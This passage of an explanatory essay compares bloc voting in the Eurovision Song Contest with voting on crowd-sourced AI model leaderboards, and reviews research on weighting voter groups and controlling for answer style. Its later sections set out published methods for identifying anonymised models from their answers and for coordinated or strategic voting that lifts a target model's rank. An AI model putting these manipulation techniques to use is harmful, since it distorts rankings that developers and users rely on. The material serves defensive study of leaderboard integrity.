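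Most of the statistical work favours shared culture over organised voting as the explanation. Blangiardo and Baio summarise three earlier regressions. Ginsburgh and Noury (2008) found that voting patterns were more closely associated with similarity in language and culture than with political friendships or conflicts. Spierdijk and Vellekoop (2006) found that geographical and social factors influenced some countries' votes, but politics did not seem to. Clerides and Stengos (2006) found some reciprocity, meaning countries tended to return each other's high scores, but no strategic voting. *Measuring Cultural Dynamics Through the Eurovision Song Contest* (2013) also describes stable cultural relations between countries in which vote trading seems to play no role.

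Reciprocal high scores can come from shared taste or from a deal. If Danes and Swedes like similar music, they will score each other highly without any deal. Germany's preference for Turkey is more informative. Blangiardo and Baio suggest that Turkish migrants in Germany may be voting for Turkey by phone. Migration on that scale is mostly one-way, so it can produce a one-way preference, whereas a deal has to offer something to both sides.

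Blangiardo and Baio say that their data can't establish intent, and better statistics on the same points wouldn't change that. Other kinds of data could:

- *Changes over time.* If Cyprus cut its points for Greece after a year in which Greece gave it little, that would look like an exchange. Musical taste shouldn't react to last year's scoreboard.
- *Taste measured outside the contest.* If Danes also stream far more Swedish music than Spaniards do, the preference exists without any vote to organise.
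- *Blind listening.* Danish and Spanish listeners could rate the songs without knowing the countries. If Danes still preferred the Swedish song, the reason would be musical. If the preference disappeared, it would be loyalty to a neighbour.
- *The vote log.* Many people voting once each is what popularity looks like. A burst of payers who each spend every vote on one song soon after an advert suggests a campaign.

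The published points contain only the first of these. The EBU and its voting partner hold the last, and the middle two would need a separate study.

Even a bloc that is not organised can change the result, depending on who can vote. In 2004 the contest introduced a semi-final, and the countries it eliminated could still vote in the final. Ukraine won with 280 points, of which 105 came from the eliminated countries. The old rule, which was also reasonable, let only finalists vote, and under it Serbia and Montenegro would have beaten Ukraine by 190 points to 175.

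Bloc votes alone aren't usually enough for a song to win, though. Bjørn Erichsen, a former Eurovision television director, pointed out that Russia needed points from 38 countries to win in 2008. Neighbours and emigrants can lift a song by a few places, but a winner also needs points from people with no particular connection to it.

### Juries as a counterweight

The organisers' main answer to blocs has been to give half the points to juries of music professionals. The argument for juries is that experts pay more attention to quality. Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, tested this on national finals, where countries choose their Eurovision entry. Factors unrelated to quality, such as the order in which the songs appeared, affected the results less when experts decided than when the public did.

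But juries also vote in blocs. Juries still awarded all the points when Yair found his three blocs in 1995, two years before the first phone votes. Mantzaris and colleagues also conclude that panels of judges show regional clustering. They describe all their data as jury votes, which can't be right for 2004 to 2008, when phone and text votes decided the final, but their point still holds for the decades before 1998.

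A jury reliably halves the weight of the public vote. Some of the public's bias cancels out if the jurors have different biases, but much of it remains if they have the same neighbours and tastes as the public. A jury also adds a new risk, because five or seven people are far easier to influence than a whole country's viewers. The contest has had trouble with jury irregularities as well as rigged phone votes.

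Eurovision juries and the public have often disagreed about the winner. According to BTA's *Bulgaria's Dara Wins Eurovision Contest* (2026), that year was the first since 2017 in which both chose the same song. A disagreement could come from bias on either side or from a catchy song that professionals find dull.

### The 2025 campaigns

In 2025 the dispute moved from neighbouring countries voting for each other to paid advertising. Israel's entry, "New Day Will Rise", won the public vote with 297 of a possible 444 points, but the juries gave it only 60 and it finished second to Austria. The Brussels Times' *Eurovision Song Contest televoting rules to be adjusted* reports that Israel got the most public votes in Belgium and Spain, while those countries' professional juries gave it no points.

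Eurovision News Spotlight, the EBU's own fact-checking network, found in *Israeli government agency paid for adverts targeting Eurovision Song Contest public vote* that the adverts had reached viewers in 35 countries in their own languages. Each video included a request to vote for the Israeli song and a reminder that viewers could "Vote up to 20 times", the limit for one payment method.

According to The Algemeiner's *Eurovision Song Contest Changes Public Voting Rules After Israel Scandal*, broadcasters in Spain, Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands complained about the vote and asked for an audit. The contest's director, Martin Green, replied that the votes had been "checked and verified" and that there was no reason to suspect irregularities.

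Both sides could be right about the facts they had. A vote is valid if a real person pays for it and stays within the limit, even if an advert prompted it. The broadcasters' complaint was about whether such votes measure liking for a song. The evidence of a campaign is strong, but the points can't show how many votes it produced. Some viewers would have voted for Israel without any advert, because they liked the song or wanted to express support for the country during the war in Gaza. The votes of this second group reflect neither shared taste nor organised voting, since these viewers share a motive unrelated to music and need no plan to act on it.

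### The 2026 rules

The EBU announced new rules in November 2025 and applied them to the 2026 contest.

The EBU cut the limit on votes from 20 to 10 per payment method, ESCToday reported. The EBU also restricted advertising. The new rules, quoted in Daily Sabah's *EBU reshapes Eurovision voting to restore audience trust*, "discourage disproportionate promotion campaigns", especially those backed by governments or other third parties. Broadcasters and artists who take part in such campaigns face sanctions. Juries returned to the semi-finals, which the public alone had decided since 2023. According to ESCBeat's *EBU Introduces Rules Change Ahead of Eurovision 2026* (2025), every jury now has seven members, at least two of them aged 18 to 25, and all members must sign a formal declaration. The EBU (2025) also promised better technical measures against coordinated or fraudulent voting.

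Halving the limit probably could not do much. Suppose 100 people in one country pay to vote. Five support a campaign's song and use all their votes on it. The other 95 cast one vote each, and the most popular rival gets 15% of those, or about 14 votes. The campaign's song gets 100 votes with a limit of 20 and 50 with a limit of 10, so it easily wins the country's 12 points either way. The rival wins only if the limit is two votes or fewer. If ordinary viewers vote more than once, the campaign's advantage shrinks, but a limit of ten still favours people who cast all ten votes for one song. The limit also applies to each payment method separately, so someone with a phone and a bank card may have 20 votes.

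The rule on advertising was first tested before the contest began. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that Green gave the Israeli broadcaster, KAN, a formal warning over videos in which that year's singer, Noam Bettan, told viewers to "vote 10 times for Israel". According to The Jerusalem Post, there were adverts in 13 languages. KAN said it followed all the EBU's rules.

In the statement reproduced by Eurovision Ireland (2026), Green said he was satisfied that the video was not part of a large campaign with outside funding. He added that such activity could not affect the overall result because of the scale of the vote, and that juries supplied half of all votes. The size of the total vote is weak reassurance, because a campaign only has to change the order of songs within individual countries. Every country awards 58 public points, so this takes the fewest votes where the fewest people vote.

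Bulgaria won the 2026 final by a wide margin. The jury and public points for the top three come from EuroMix (2026). The fourth row uses totals from Al-Monitor (2026) and jury points from Euronews (2026).

| Country | Juries | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 204 | 312 | 516 |
| Israel | 123 | 220 | 343 |
| Romania | 64 | 232 | 296 |
| Australia | 165 | 122 | 287 |

Israel's share of the possible public points fell from 67% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, but too much else changed to attribute the fall to the new rules. Israel had a different song and singer, and RTÉ's *Bulgaria wins Eurovision Song Contest for the first time in Vienna* (2026) reports that Ireland, Spain, the Netherlands, Iceland and Slovenia boycotted the contest. Israel had won Spain's public vote in 2025, so Spain's absence alone would have reduced Israel's points.

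The gap between jury and public points is no better as a test. Romania got 168 more points from the public than from the juries, while Israel got 97 more. An organiser who took a large gap as a sign of a campaign would have investigated Romania first.

Bulgaria came first with both the juries and the public in 2026, so it would have won with or without juries. Its margin of 173 points also makes it unlikely that the limit on votes changed the winner. The contest therefore gives no evidence that the new rules would protect a close result.

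The EBU evidently did not consider the problem solved. In August 2026 ntv's *ESC-Publikumsvoting soll komplett umgekrempelt werden* (2026) reported a plan to prevent mobilised mass voting for single countries by having viewers vote online for three favourites. Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026) gives details from a proposal that The Euro Trip podcast obtained. Each voter would submit one ranking of three songs, worth 12, 10 and 8 points, and phone voting would end by 2028. Broadcasters have until 8 January 2027 to respond, and the EBU has not yet adopted the plan.

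This would reduce a small group's influence far more than the 2026 limit did. In the same example of 100 payers, the five supporters could give their song 60 points in total, and each would have to give 18 of their 30 points to other songs. The other 95 payers would give 2,850 points, so a rival with 15% of those would get about 430. A campaign would then need to persuade many people, because its few existing supporters could not give the song any more points.

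### From televotes to arenas

An arena can use the central idea of the Eurovision research, which is to compare how one group votes on a candidate with how everyone else votes on the same candidate, over many occasions. It can also pull estimates for small groups towards the average, as that research does. The same main limitation applies, because a group term measures how strong a preference is but does not identify its cause. Voting in an arena also differs from voting in Eurovision in four ways that change what a group term means.

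Eurovision viewers know which country each song represents, whereas Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. If German-speaking visitors keep preferring one model but can't tell which model wrote which answer, the reason has to be something in the answers, such as better German or a more formal tone. Loyalty to a company or a country can affect the votes only if people recognise the model. An operator could therefore check whether a group's preference persists on questions where the models are hard to tell apart by style. If the preference is strong only where recognition is easy, loyalty or organised voting becomes more likely.

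Random pairing makes it much harder to concentrate votes. A Eurovision supporter with ten votes can give all ten to one song. If all 427 models on Arena's text board had equal chances of selection, a visitor who voted ten times would have less than a 5% chance of meeting their favourite. A limit on votes per person would therefore restrict an arena campaign far more than a Eurovision one, unless the campaign was for a new model, which the site shows more often. Random pairing also makes it harder to learn what each voter prefers. In the Arena data that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used for their simulations, the average user had cast 3.5 votes, too few to estimate a lasting preference. An arena therefore has to pool its voters into groups, for instance by language or subject. Eurovision voters are already grouped by country, and researchers get a full ranking from each country every year.

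Arena visitors also write their own questions, which is the hardest difference to deal with. Everyone who votes in a Eurovision final has heard the same songs, so when Denmark scores a song higher than Spain does, only the voters differ. On an arena, German speakers mostly ask in German and programmers mostly ask about code. If programmers prefer one model, they may have different taste or the model may be better at code, and a group term would look the same in both cases. To separate the two, an operator would have to show several groups the same questions and answers, or compare groups only within the same kind of question.

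Finally, a Eurovision country that doubles its phone votes still awards 58 points, whereas a group's influence on an arena grows with every vote it casts. If a model wins 50% of its comparisons with most voters and 60% with one enthusiastic group that casts 10% of the votes, it wins 51% overall. If the group's share grows to 20%, the model wins 52%, which is worth another 7 rating points. Between sixth and fifteenth place on the text board of 22 November 2026, that was almost six places, and the model could gain them without anyone changing their mind or breaking a rule. Stratified weighting would prevent this by giving each group a fixed share of the result. But each vote in a small group would then count for more, as in Eurovision, so a campaign could get the same effect with fewer people by joining that group.

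## Checking who votes and what they ask

An operator can give each group of voters a fixed share of the result only if it knows which group each voter belongs to. Most arena operators publish little about their voters' groups, and some may not know them.

### What arenas publish about their voters

Arena describes its voters as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but its FAQ gives no figures. Each vote it releases includes the prompt, the outcome and the two models' names. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found no demographic information in the released data, so they grouped voters by the language of their prompts. The company may hold more than it releases, since LMArena's *Privacy Policy* lists city, country, postal code and age among the data it may collect.

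The mix of prompts can be uneven, for example in language. Khalaf and colleagues took votes on 23 models from April to July 2025 and kept those in the four most common languages. English had 26,172 votes, Polish 4,842, Russian 3,530 and Chinese 2,565. Polish prompts had almost twice as much influence on the ranking as Chinese prompts, although far more people speak Chinese.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs an arena called SEAL Showdown and publishes much more. It verifies its users and allows each person one account. The figures below come from its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

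| Characteristic | Share of Showdown users |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 58.2% |
| Aged 55 or over | 7.4% |
| College degree or higher | 88.6% |
| Living in Asia | 32.3% |
| Living in North America | 25.0% |
| Living in Europe | 20.4% |

Showdown's voters use Scale AI's Outlier platform, where people do paid work on AI training data. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voting itself is unpaid, but that voters get free access to the models. The group's make-up is known, though Scale AI's tables don't include sex. Nearly nine in ten voters have a degree, so they are not a cross-section of the public. Scale AI says its users work in more than 200 professional domains. English accounts for 64.8% of the prompts.

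The questions differ between arenas as much as the voters do. About a third of the votes on Arena's text board concern software. On Showdown, coding makes up 12.4% of prompts. In HUMAINE, a study described below, 2.4% of conversations involved technical assistance and 71.5% involved looking for information. These categories don't match exactly, but Arena clearly tests coding more than the other two do.

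The French government's arena, Compar:IA, has published a ranking since November 2025. Its operators warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that the prompts, the user population and self-selection all influence the result, and that positions are only indicative.

### Asking a panel instead

Researchers can avoid self-selected voters by recruiting people whose characteristics they know. An early example is the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024 to study how judgements of AI models differ between people and cultures.

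Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, paid 23,404 people in the US and UK £9 an hour to compare 28 models for the HUMAINE leaderboard. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then picked a winner overall and on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. The sample covered 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group.

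Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by counting the places between each model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

| Groups defined by | Average shift in rank, out of 28 models |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

If the groups' rankings were unrelated to the overall one, the average shift would be about 9.3 places. So the groups mostly agree, and people of different politics or ethnicity agree more than people of different ages. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and also led on all four narrower qualities. Prolific notes that some models performed consistently across the groups while others varied much more.

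Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. With about 2,000 comparisons in a group, the average model has fewer than 190, so the rule used earlier gives a margin of 50 points or more. The statistical model narrows this margin by sharing information between groups but can't eliminate it. But chance should affect all three kinds of group about equally, so the larger shift for age is probably real. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have asked different questions.

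### How much language matters

Comparisons between languages suggest larger differences, but the evidence is weaker. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted a separate ranking to each language, language family and combination of language and task that had at least 50 votes. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Grok 4, one of the five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

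A group with 50 votes has only about two comparisons per model, so its ranking is mostly luck. Moondra and colleagues also scored each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes rankings based on few votes look more accurate than they are. But they found that grouping votes by language produced more decisive rankings than grouping them at random, which suggests language has some real effect.

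Their most striking figure is that in 72% of the decisive votes, someone else had voted the other way on the same two models. This is weaker evidence of differing tastes than it looks, because it would happen even if all voters had the same taste. If every voter had a 55% chance of preferring model A to model B, about 90% of the votes would cancel out.

Khalaf and colleagues looked for pairs of models whose order reversed between languages. In the pair with the most disagreement, voters favoured Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash on English prompts (54 votes), but favoured Gemini on Chinese (5), Polish (17) and Russian (10) prompts. With 23 models there are 253 pairs to search, so reversals based on so few votes are easy to find by chance.

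### Measuring a bloc with group terms

An operator who knows the voters' groups can measure these differences directly, by adding group terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B, for a voter in group g = (a − b) + (A's term in g − B's term in g)

The letters a and b are the general scores, as before. For each model, the group terms must average zero across the groups. Otherwise the software could add 10 to a model's general score, subtract 10 from all its group terms and predict the same votes.

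HUMAINE uses this method, with terms for each participant's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. It also treats a tie as a third possible outcome. Like the Eurovision regression, it pulls uncertain terms towards the average, and it pulls harder on dimensions where groups differ less. If ethnic groups hardly differ on most AI models, for example, a large ethnicity term for any one AI model requires more evidence.

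Suppose that 10% of an arena's voters prefer model A in 70% of its comparisons, and that everyone else prefers it in 50%. The bloc's odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The natural logarithm of that is 0.85, so members of the bloc place A about 147 points higher than other voters do. A's overall win rate is

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 50% = 52%

which is worth about 14 points. On Arena's text board of 22 November 2026, a gain of that size would have taken a model from fifteenth place past sixth.

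If the operator knows from a survey that such people make up only 2% of users and weights their votes to match, A wins 50.4% and gains about 3 points.

| Bloc's share of the result | A's win rate | A's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54.0% | 28 points |
| 10% | 52.0% | 14 points |
| 2% | 50.4% | 3 points |

The gain is roughly the bloc's share multiplied by 147 points, so an operator can use the group terms to calculate how far any change in the mix of voters would move a model.

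Measuring group terms takes a lot of votes. To estimate one group's opinion of one model to within ±20 points, an arena needs about 1,150 comparisons of that model by that group. For 427 models, that is almost 250,000 votes from each group, or 2.7% of all votes on Arena's text board. Arena can probably collect that many for its most common languages but not for most others.

The operator can separate programmers' taste from their choice of questions by also adding terms for the kind of prompt. The programmers' term then compares them with other people who ask about code, which works only if enough non-programmers do so. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, let voters' tastes vary with the prompt and found that voters differed mainly over style, such as tone, formatting and length. Voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code but disliked it in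 most practical advice. Some apparent differences between groups of people therefore probably come from what they ask.

### Moving a model with honest votes

If models' strengths vary with the prompt, changing what people ask can change the ranking. In strategic prompting, a model's supporters ask many questions of a kind it is unusually good at and vote honestly for the better answer. They don't need to recognise the model, because it wins more often on these questions than it would on an ordinary mix.

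Fleisig and colleagues tested this on their set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, among languages with at least 20 comparisons. They then added up to 10,000 votes by copying random comparisons in that language, with their recorded results, and refitted the ranking. Models rose by up to 15 places.

| Model | Language | Place before | Place after |
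|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33rd | 18th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Croatian | 38th | 23rd |
| Phi-3 Medium | Scots | 46th | 32nd |

Copying the same 20 comparisons 500 times probably overstates the effect of prompting in rare languages. Twenty comparisons are too few for each of 55 models to appear even once, so a model may lead in a language because of one or two lucky wins, which the copying then repeats. Real voters asking new questions in Scots would reveal how good the model's Scots is. The researchers' regression supports this explanation, because the best predictor of a large gain was a small number of comparisons in the model's best language.

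Their second test is less open to this problem. They split the prompts using Arena's existing labels for complexity, creativity, domain knowledge and mathematics. These categories are probably much larger than Scots, but models still rose by up to 14 places.

Adding as few as 500 prompts, or 0.5% of the votes, moved some models. The same share of votes on Arena's main text board would be about 46,000. In simulations, a fixed share of strategic prompts moved models slightly further when the set of votes was larger.

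Strategic prompting is hard to police because each vote is honest. An operator might notice a sudden rise in Hungarian prompts, but would have more trouble spotting extra maths questions. The same shift can happen without anyone planning it, for instance after a newspaper in one country writes about the site. If developers reuse the arena's prompts to test new models offline, those tests will be skewed in the same way.

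### Fixed shares and separate boards

Stratified weighting is the most direct remedy. The operator multiplies each vote by its group's intended share of the result, divided by that group's actual share of the votes. If the operator groups votes by language, ten thousand extra prompts in Hungarian would leave Hungarian with the same influence as before.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and weighting the groups evenly, but they did not test this. Their data contain about 40 languages, so equal weights would give each language 2.5% of the result. In a set of 100,000 votes, a language with only 20 votes would count as much as 2,500 votes, and a handful of people could control that influence. An operator would do better to base the weights on real use and combine rare languages into one group.

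Weighting also makes the scores less precise, and raising a group's share reduces precision much more than lowering it. Cutting a group's share from 10% of the votes to 2% widens the margins of error by about 3%, while raising a share from 2% to 10% widens them by about 15% and makes each vote in the group count more than five times as much as a vote outside it.

HUMAINE takes its shares from the US and UK censuses, which suits a question about the general public. For an arena, a better reference might be what people ask AI models in everyday use. Caoui weighted prompts to match a study of ChatGPT conversations when estimating how much consumers benefit from new models.

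Operators can avoid deciding how much each group of votes should count toward a single ranking by publishing separate boards. Arena already has one for each subject, and Scale AI lets readers view rankings by country, education, profession, language and age. Someone choosing a model for Polish customers should look at how it does in Polish, whatever its overall rank.

However, each separate board has fewer votes. The table applies the earlier rule for margins to the votes that Khalaf and colleagues used, as if each language had its own board.

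| Language | Votes on 23 models | Comparisons per model | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 2,276 | ±14 points |
| Polish | 4,842 | 421 | ±33 points |
| Russian | 3,530 | 307 | ±39 points |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 223 | ±46 points |

Arena has more votes than it releases, so its own margins would be narrower. Small boards also take fewer votes to manipulate.

Moondra and colleagues propose a compromise, a set of five rankings chosen so that at least one of them predicts each vote well. The five covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking. This does not show that voters fall into five types, because high coverage is easy to achieve. A ranking and its exact reverse, both with wide gaps between models, would together cover almost every vote, since one of the two always matches the voter's choice.

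### Controls for length and style

Voters may also choose an answer for its presentation. On Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI therefore adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length, formatting and loading time. The software estimates how much each difference sways voters and subtracts the effect from the models' scores.

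With the controls applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from first to fourth. GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first, and Claude Opus 4 from sixth to third. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of more careful thought.

Such controls correct for the average taste of all voters, so they don't stop one group from outvoting another. They can also remove credit for real quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more. If, as Caoui found, people value formatting most when looking for information or practical advice, a single correction for every kind of question is only approximate.

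*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA on 116 models, tests whether adjusted rankings are closer to the truth by comparing them with outside leaderboards. This check is useful for any operator, as long as the outside leaderboards measure something its voters care about.

### Smoothing over similar prompts

Fleisig and colleagues also propose a change to the Bradley-Terry model that would limit the influence of many similar comparisons without sorting prompts into groups. In the usual model, each answer has the strength of the model that wrote it. In the new version, its strength is a sum over every answer in the data:

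smoothed strength of an answer = sum of (strength of each answer's model × similarity to this answer)

The similarity is high when the prompts resemble each other and so do the answers. The chance that one answer beats another is its smoothed strength divided by the sum of their smoothed strengths.

If supporters add thousands of similar questions that their model wins, those answers are counted in the sums for both sides of many related comparisons. Raising the model's score then also strengthens some of the answers it has to beat, so each extra win should raise its score less than the last. A model would need to win on many different kinds of question to move far up the leaderboard.

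Nobody has published a test of this proposal on real votes, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that calculating the similarities may take a lot of computation. The operator would also have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours. If the definition is too broad, the two answers in a comparison will have almost the same smoothed strength, and the votes will give little information about which model is better.

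### Requiring agreement between groups

Another approach counts support only if it comes from people who usually disagree. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, does this in Community Notes, where users write and rate notes that add context to posts. As *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains, X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum find it helpful, to simplify slightly. The software predicts each rating with a formula:

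rating = average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software calculates each position as a number from the pattern of ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last part of the formula accounts for the high ratings, so the note's general helpfulness stays low and the note doesn't appear. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also checks that the note's position isn't too extreme, and it gives each person a single position to avoid reading too much into limited data.

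An arena could use the same method with models in place of notes, but most of its visitors cast only a few votes. On Showdown, about 60% of users had taken part in three comparisons or fewer, which is too few to place them on a scale.

An operator could use known groups instead, such as languages, and rank each model by its lowest score in any group. The bloc in the worked example would then not help model A, because the other 90% of voters rate it no higher than its rivals. But one group could pull down the ranking of a model that everyone else likes, so a campaign could hurt a rival by voting against it only in the smallest group. Models with few votes would also tend to be ranked too low, since the lowest of several uncertain scores is usually an underestimate.

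Khalaf and colleagues tested a related method on real votes. It produces a mix of models, with a probability for each, instead of a ranking. It chooses the mix that does best against its strongest opponent, assuming the least favourable weights for the groups. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how far those weights can differ from the groups' actual shares of the vote.

With the setting at 0, the method put nearly all the weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the setting rose, the method added models such as o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which did better in some languages. On the 20% of votes the researchers set aside for testing, the win rate rose for the worst-served language and fell modestly for the best-served. This is better evidence of real language differences than the reversed pairs, because the test votes played no part in choosing the mix. However, a mix doesn't show which model ranks fourth.

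A leaderboard can reasonably have goals other than agreement between voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large minority should see its favourite near the top even if most people dislike it. Suppose that 60% of voters rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The Bradley-Terry ranking puts a, b and c in the top three, though 40% of voters like those models least. Under the paper's rule, no more than a third of voters may prefer a model outside the top three to every model in it. Since 40% of voters prefer f to a, b and c, f has to move into the top three. A rule that required agreement between the two groups would not move it up.

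The same paper shows that pooled votes can't reveal such a minority. The researchers construct a second population with the same win rate for every pair of models, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. An arena has to ask the same person about several models to tell the two populations apart. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in line with the number of top places covered.

In experiments based on Arena data, the usual ranking sometimes broke the rule, and the new method came much closer to meeting it. The mathematical guarantee is looser, allowing up to about 16/k of voters to prefer some model outside the top k. For a top ten, that limit is above 100%, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

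### Who chooses the weights

One objection to weighting is that someone has to choose the weights. An arena that works directly with the companies it ranks, as Arena does when it tests their unreleased models, could choose weights that favour one of them, or appear to.

Khalaf and colleagues reply that a pooled score already weights each group by the number of votes it happens to cast. In the 2025 data, this gave Polish prompts almost twice the weight of Chinese ones, which nobody would have chosen on purpose. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that pooled rankings on politically sensitive questions may reflect the values of the most active groups.

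Leaving votes unweighted is also a choice, but weighting them still raises a worry about favouritism, because an operator who can change the weights after seeing the results can change the winner. Operators can reduce that risk by taking the weights from an outside source, such as a census or a survey of how people use AI, and publishing them before the votes come in. They can also let readers set their own weights, as *Who Defines "Best"?* suggests.

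Operators can then recalculate the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights and publish each model's range of ranks. In the worked example, giving the bloc one more percentage point of weight raises model A's score by about 1.4 points. That is more than the average gap between adjacent models from sixth to fifteenth place on Arena's text board in November 2026. No census or survey can determine the right weights that precisely, so the order of those models depends partly on how much each group's votes count.

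## Making coordinated voting costly

Reweighting groups does little against coordinated voters, since they can join whichever group counts most. An operator can also make coordinated votes harder to cast. To coordinate in an arena, voters have to work out which model wrote an answer, then vote for or against that model regardless of the answer's quality. Arenas hide the models' names to prevent identification, but this is a weak barrier.

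### How well outsiders can identify a model

Three teams have measured model identification, and their figures look further apart than they are because each team set a different task.

| Team | Task | Result | Result from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Decide whether an answer came from the target model, when half of them did | Over 95% correct for most of 22 models | 50% |
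| Fleisig and colleagues, open-weight models | Pick out the target's answers, when a quarter were its own | Over 80% of picks correct for most models | 25% |
| Fleisig and colleagues, closed models | Same | 40–50% of picks correct | 25% |
| Min and colleagues | Name the model out of 25 | 77–80% correct | 4% |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues had a program compare the target model's answers with other models' answers to the same question. Simple differences in word choice were enough to reach 95% accuracy. The length of an answer alone gave the right result about 70% of the time.

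Detecting the target is harder in a live arena than in this test. The target wrote half of the test answers, but on a board of 129 models it appears in only about one comparison out of 65. If the program raises a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons without the target, then in 1,000 comparisons it would find about 15 real appearances and raise about 49 false alarms, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. On a board of 427 models, more than nine out of ten would be wrong.

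The simulations in the same paper assumed a 5% error rate, but the published vote counts almost exactly match the number of times the target appeared, so they seem to leave out votes cast on false alarms. Those votes are spread over many models and probably do the campaign little harm. But a real campaign would cast several times as many votes as the published counts, giving an operator more votes to notice.

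Fleisig and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three closed ones from OpenAI. For the open-weight models, they could calculate, word by word, how likely each model was to produce a given answer. The closed models don't allow that, so they generated one new answer from each model and measured how closely the text matched. The figure for closed models is probably lower because this method is cruder. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did about as well on closed models as on open ones.

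Min and colleagues also tried their program on 360 answers from Chatbot Arena's own site. It identified 328 of them correctly, though all 360 came from only three models.

A company can identify its own model more reliably than any outsider can, because it can record everything the model writes. A leaderboard operator should therefore assume that anyone determined enough can identify a model even when its name is hidden, and rely on other controls.

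### Why votes on other models help too

Someone who votes only when the target model appears has to skip almost every comparison. In 20,000 comparisons on a board of 129 models, a given model appears about 310 times. Votes in the other roughly 19,690 comparisons can still change its rank, as in the earlier example of three models.

Suppose ten models rank just above the target. Each of them also appears about 310 times, so a group that votes against all ten can influence roughly 3,000 more comparisons. If the models have similar records, each rival falls about as far as the target rises, and each gap closes about twice as fast.

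Min and colleagues tested how much attackers gain by also voting on comparisons that don't include the model they want to promote. They took about 1.7 million historical Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, used 90% as the existing record and kept the rest to stand in for other users. They added 20,000 votes to promote each of six target models, which started in about 92nd place on average. Voting only on comparisons that included the target raised it about 4 places, and voting on every comparison raised it about 10.

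For those figures, the researchers assumed that the voters know every model's identity and that nobody else votes in the meantime. They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time.

| Condition | Places gained using only the target's comparisons | Places gained using all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everything known, no other voters | about 4 | about 10 |
| Models unidentified in 10% of comparisons | 5 | 8 |
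| Models unidentified in 50% of comparisons | 2 | 4–6 |
| Target appears half as often as usual | 3 | 8 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5–6 |
| 100,000 votes from other users | 4 | 8–10 |

The 4 in the first row seems to be an average over several versions of the narrower strategy, while the rows below use the version that skips every comparison without the target. This would explain why the second row is slightly higher.

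Votes from other users made little difference, even when they outnumbered the coordinated votes five to one. Honest votes mostly confirm the existing scores, and 100,000 of them are few compared with the 1.5 million already recorded. Coordinated votes lost more of their effect when the voters often failed to identify the models, but they still worked when the voters could identify the models in only half of the comparisons.

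The fifth row is the most worrying for an operator because it shows that a model can rise five or six places without appearing in any new comparison. Showing a suspicious model less often would therefore not be enough to protect the ranking.

The ranges in the last column come from two versions of the wider strategy, one that needs the full record of past votes and one that needs only the public leaderboard scores. The two versions performed almost equally well on the large board, so withholding the vote data would do little to protect an arena, and it would prevent outsiders from checking the ranking.

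Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes, in which a program had to identify the models from their answers. The version that used the full vote record raised the target model about 5 places on average, and the other version raised it about 3, compared with about 2 for voting on the target alone. Correcting the scores for answer length did not help much, as the average gain was still about 4 places.

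Fleisig and colleagues achieved larger gains by adding more votes. When they added up to 10,000 votes to a record of about 100,000, the strongest strategy raised one model by 20 places and 23 of the 55 models by more than ten. A simpler strategy raised models by up to 15 places. It requires voters to identify only the target model, because they vote for the worse answer in every comparison without it.

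The simpler strategy brought fifteen models into the top five, one at a time, while the stronger one brought in eight. The stronger strategy tests the effect of each vote before choosing, but it looks only one vote ahead, so it can miss choices that help later.

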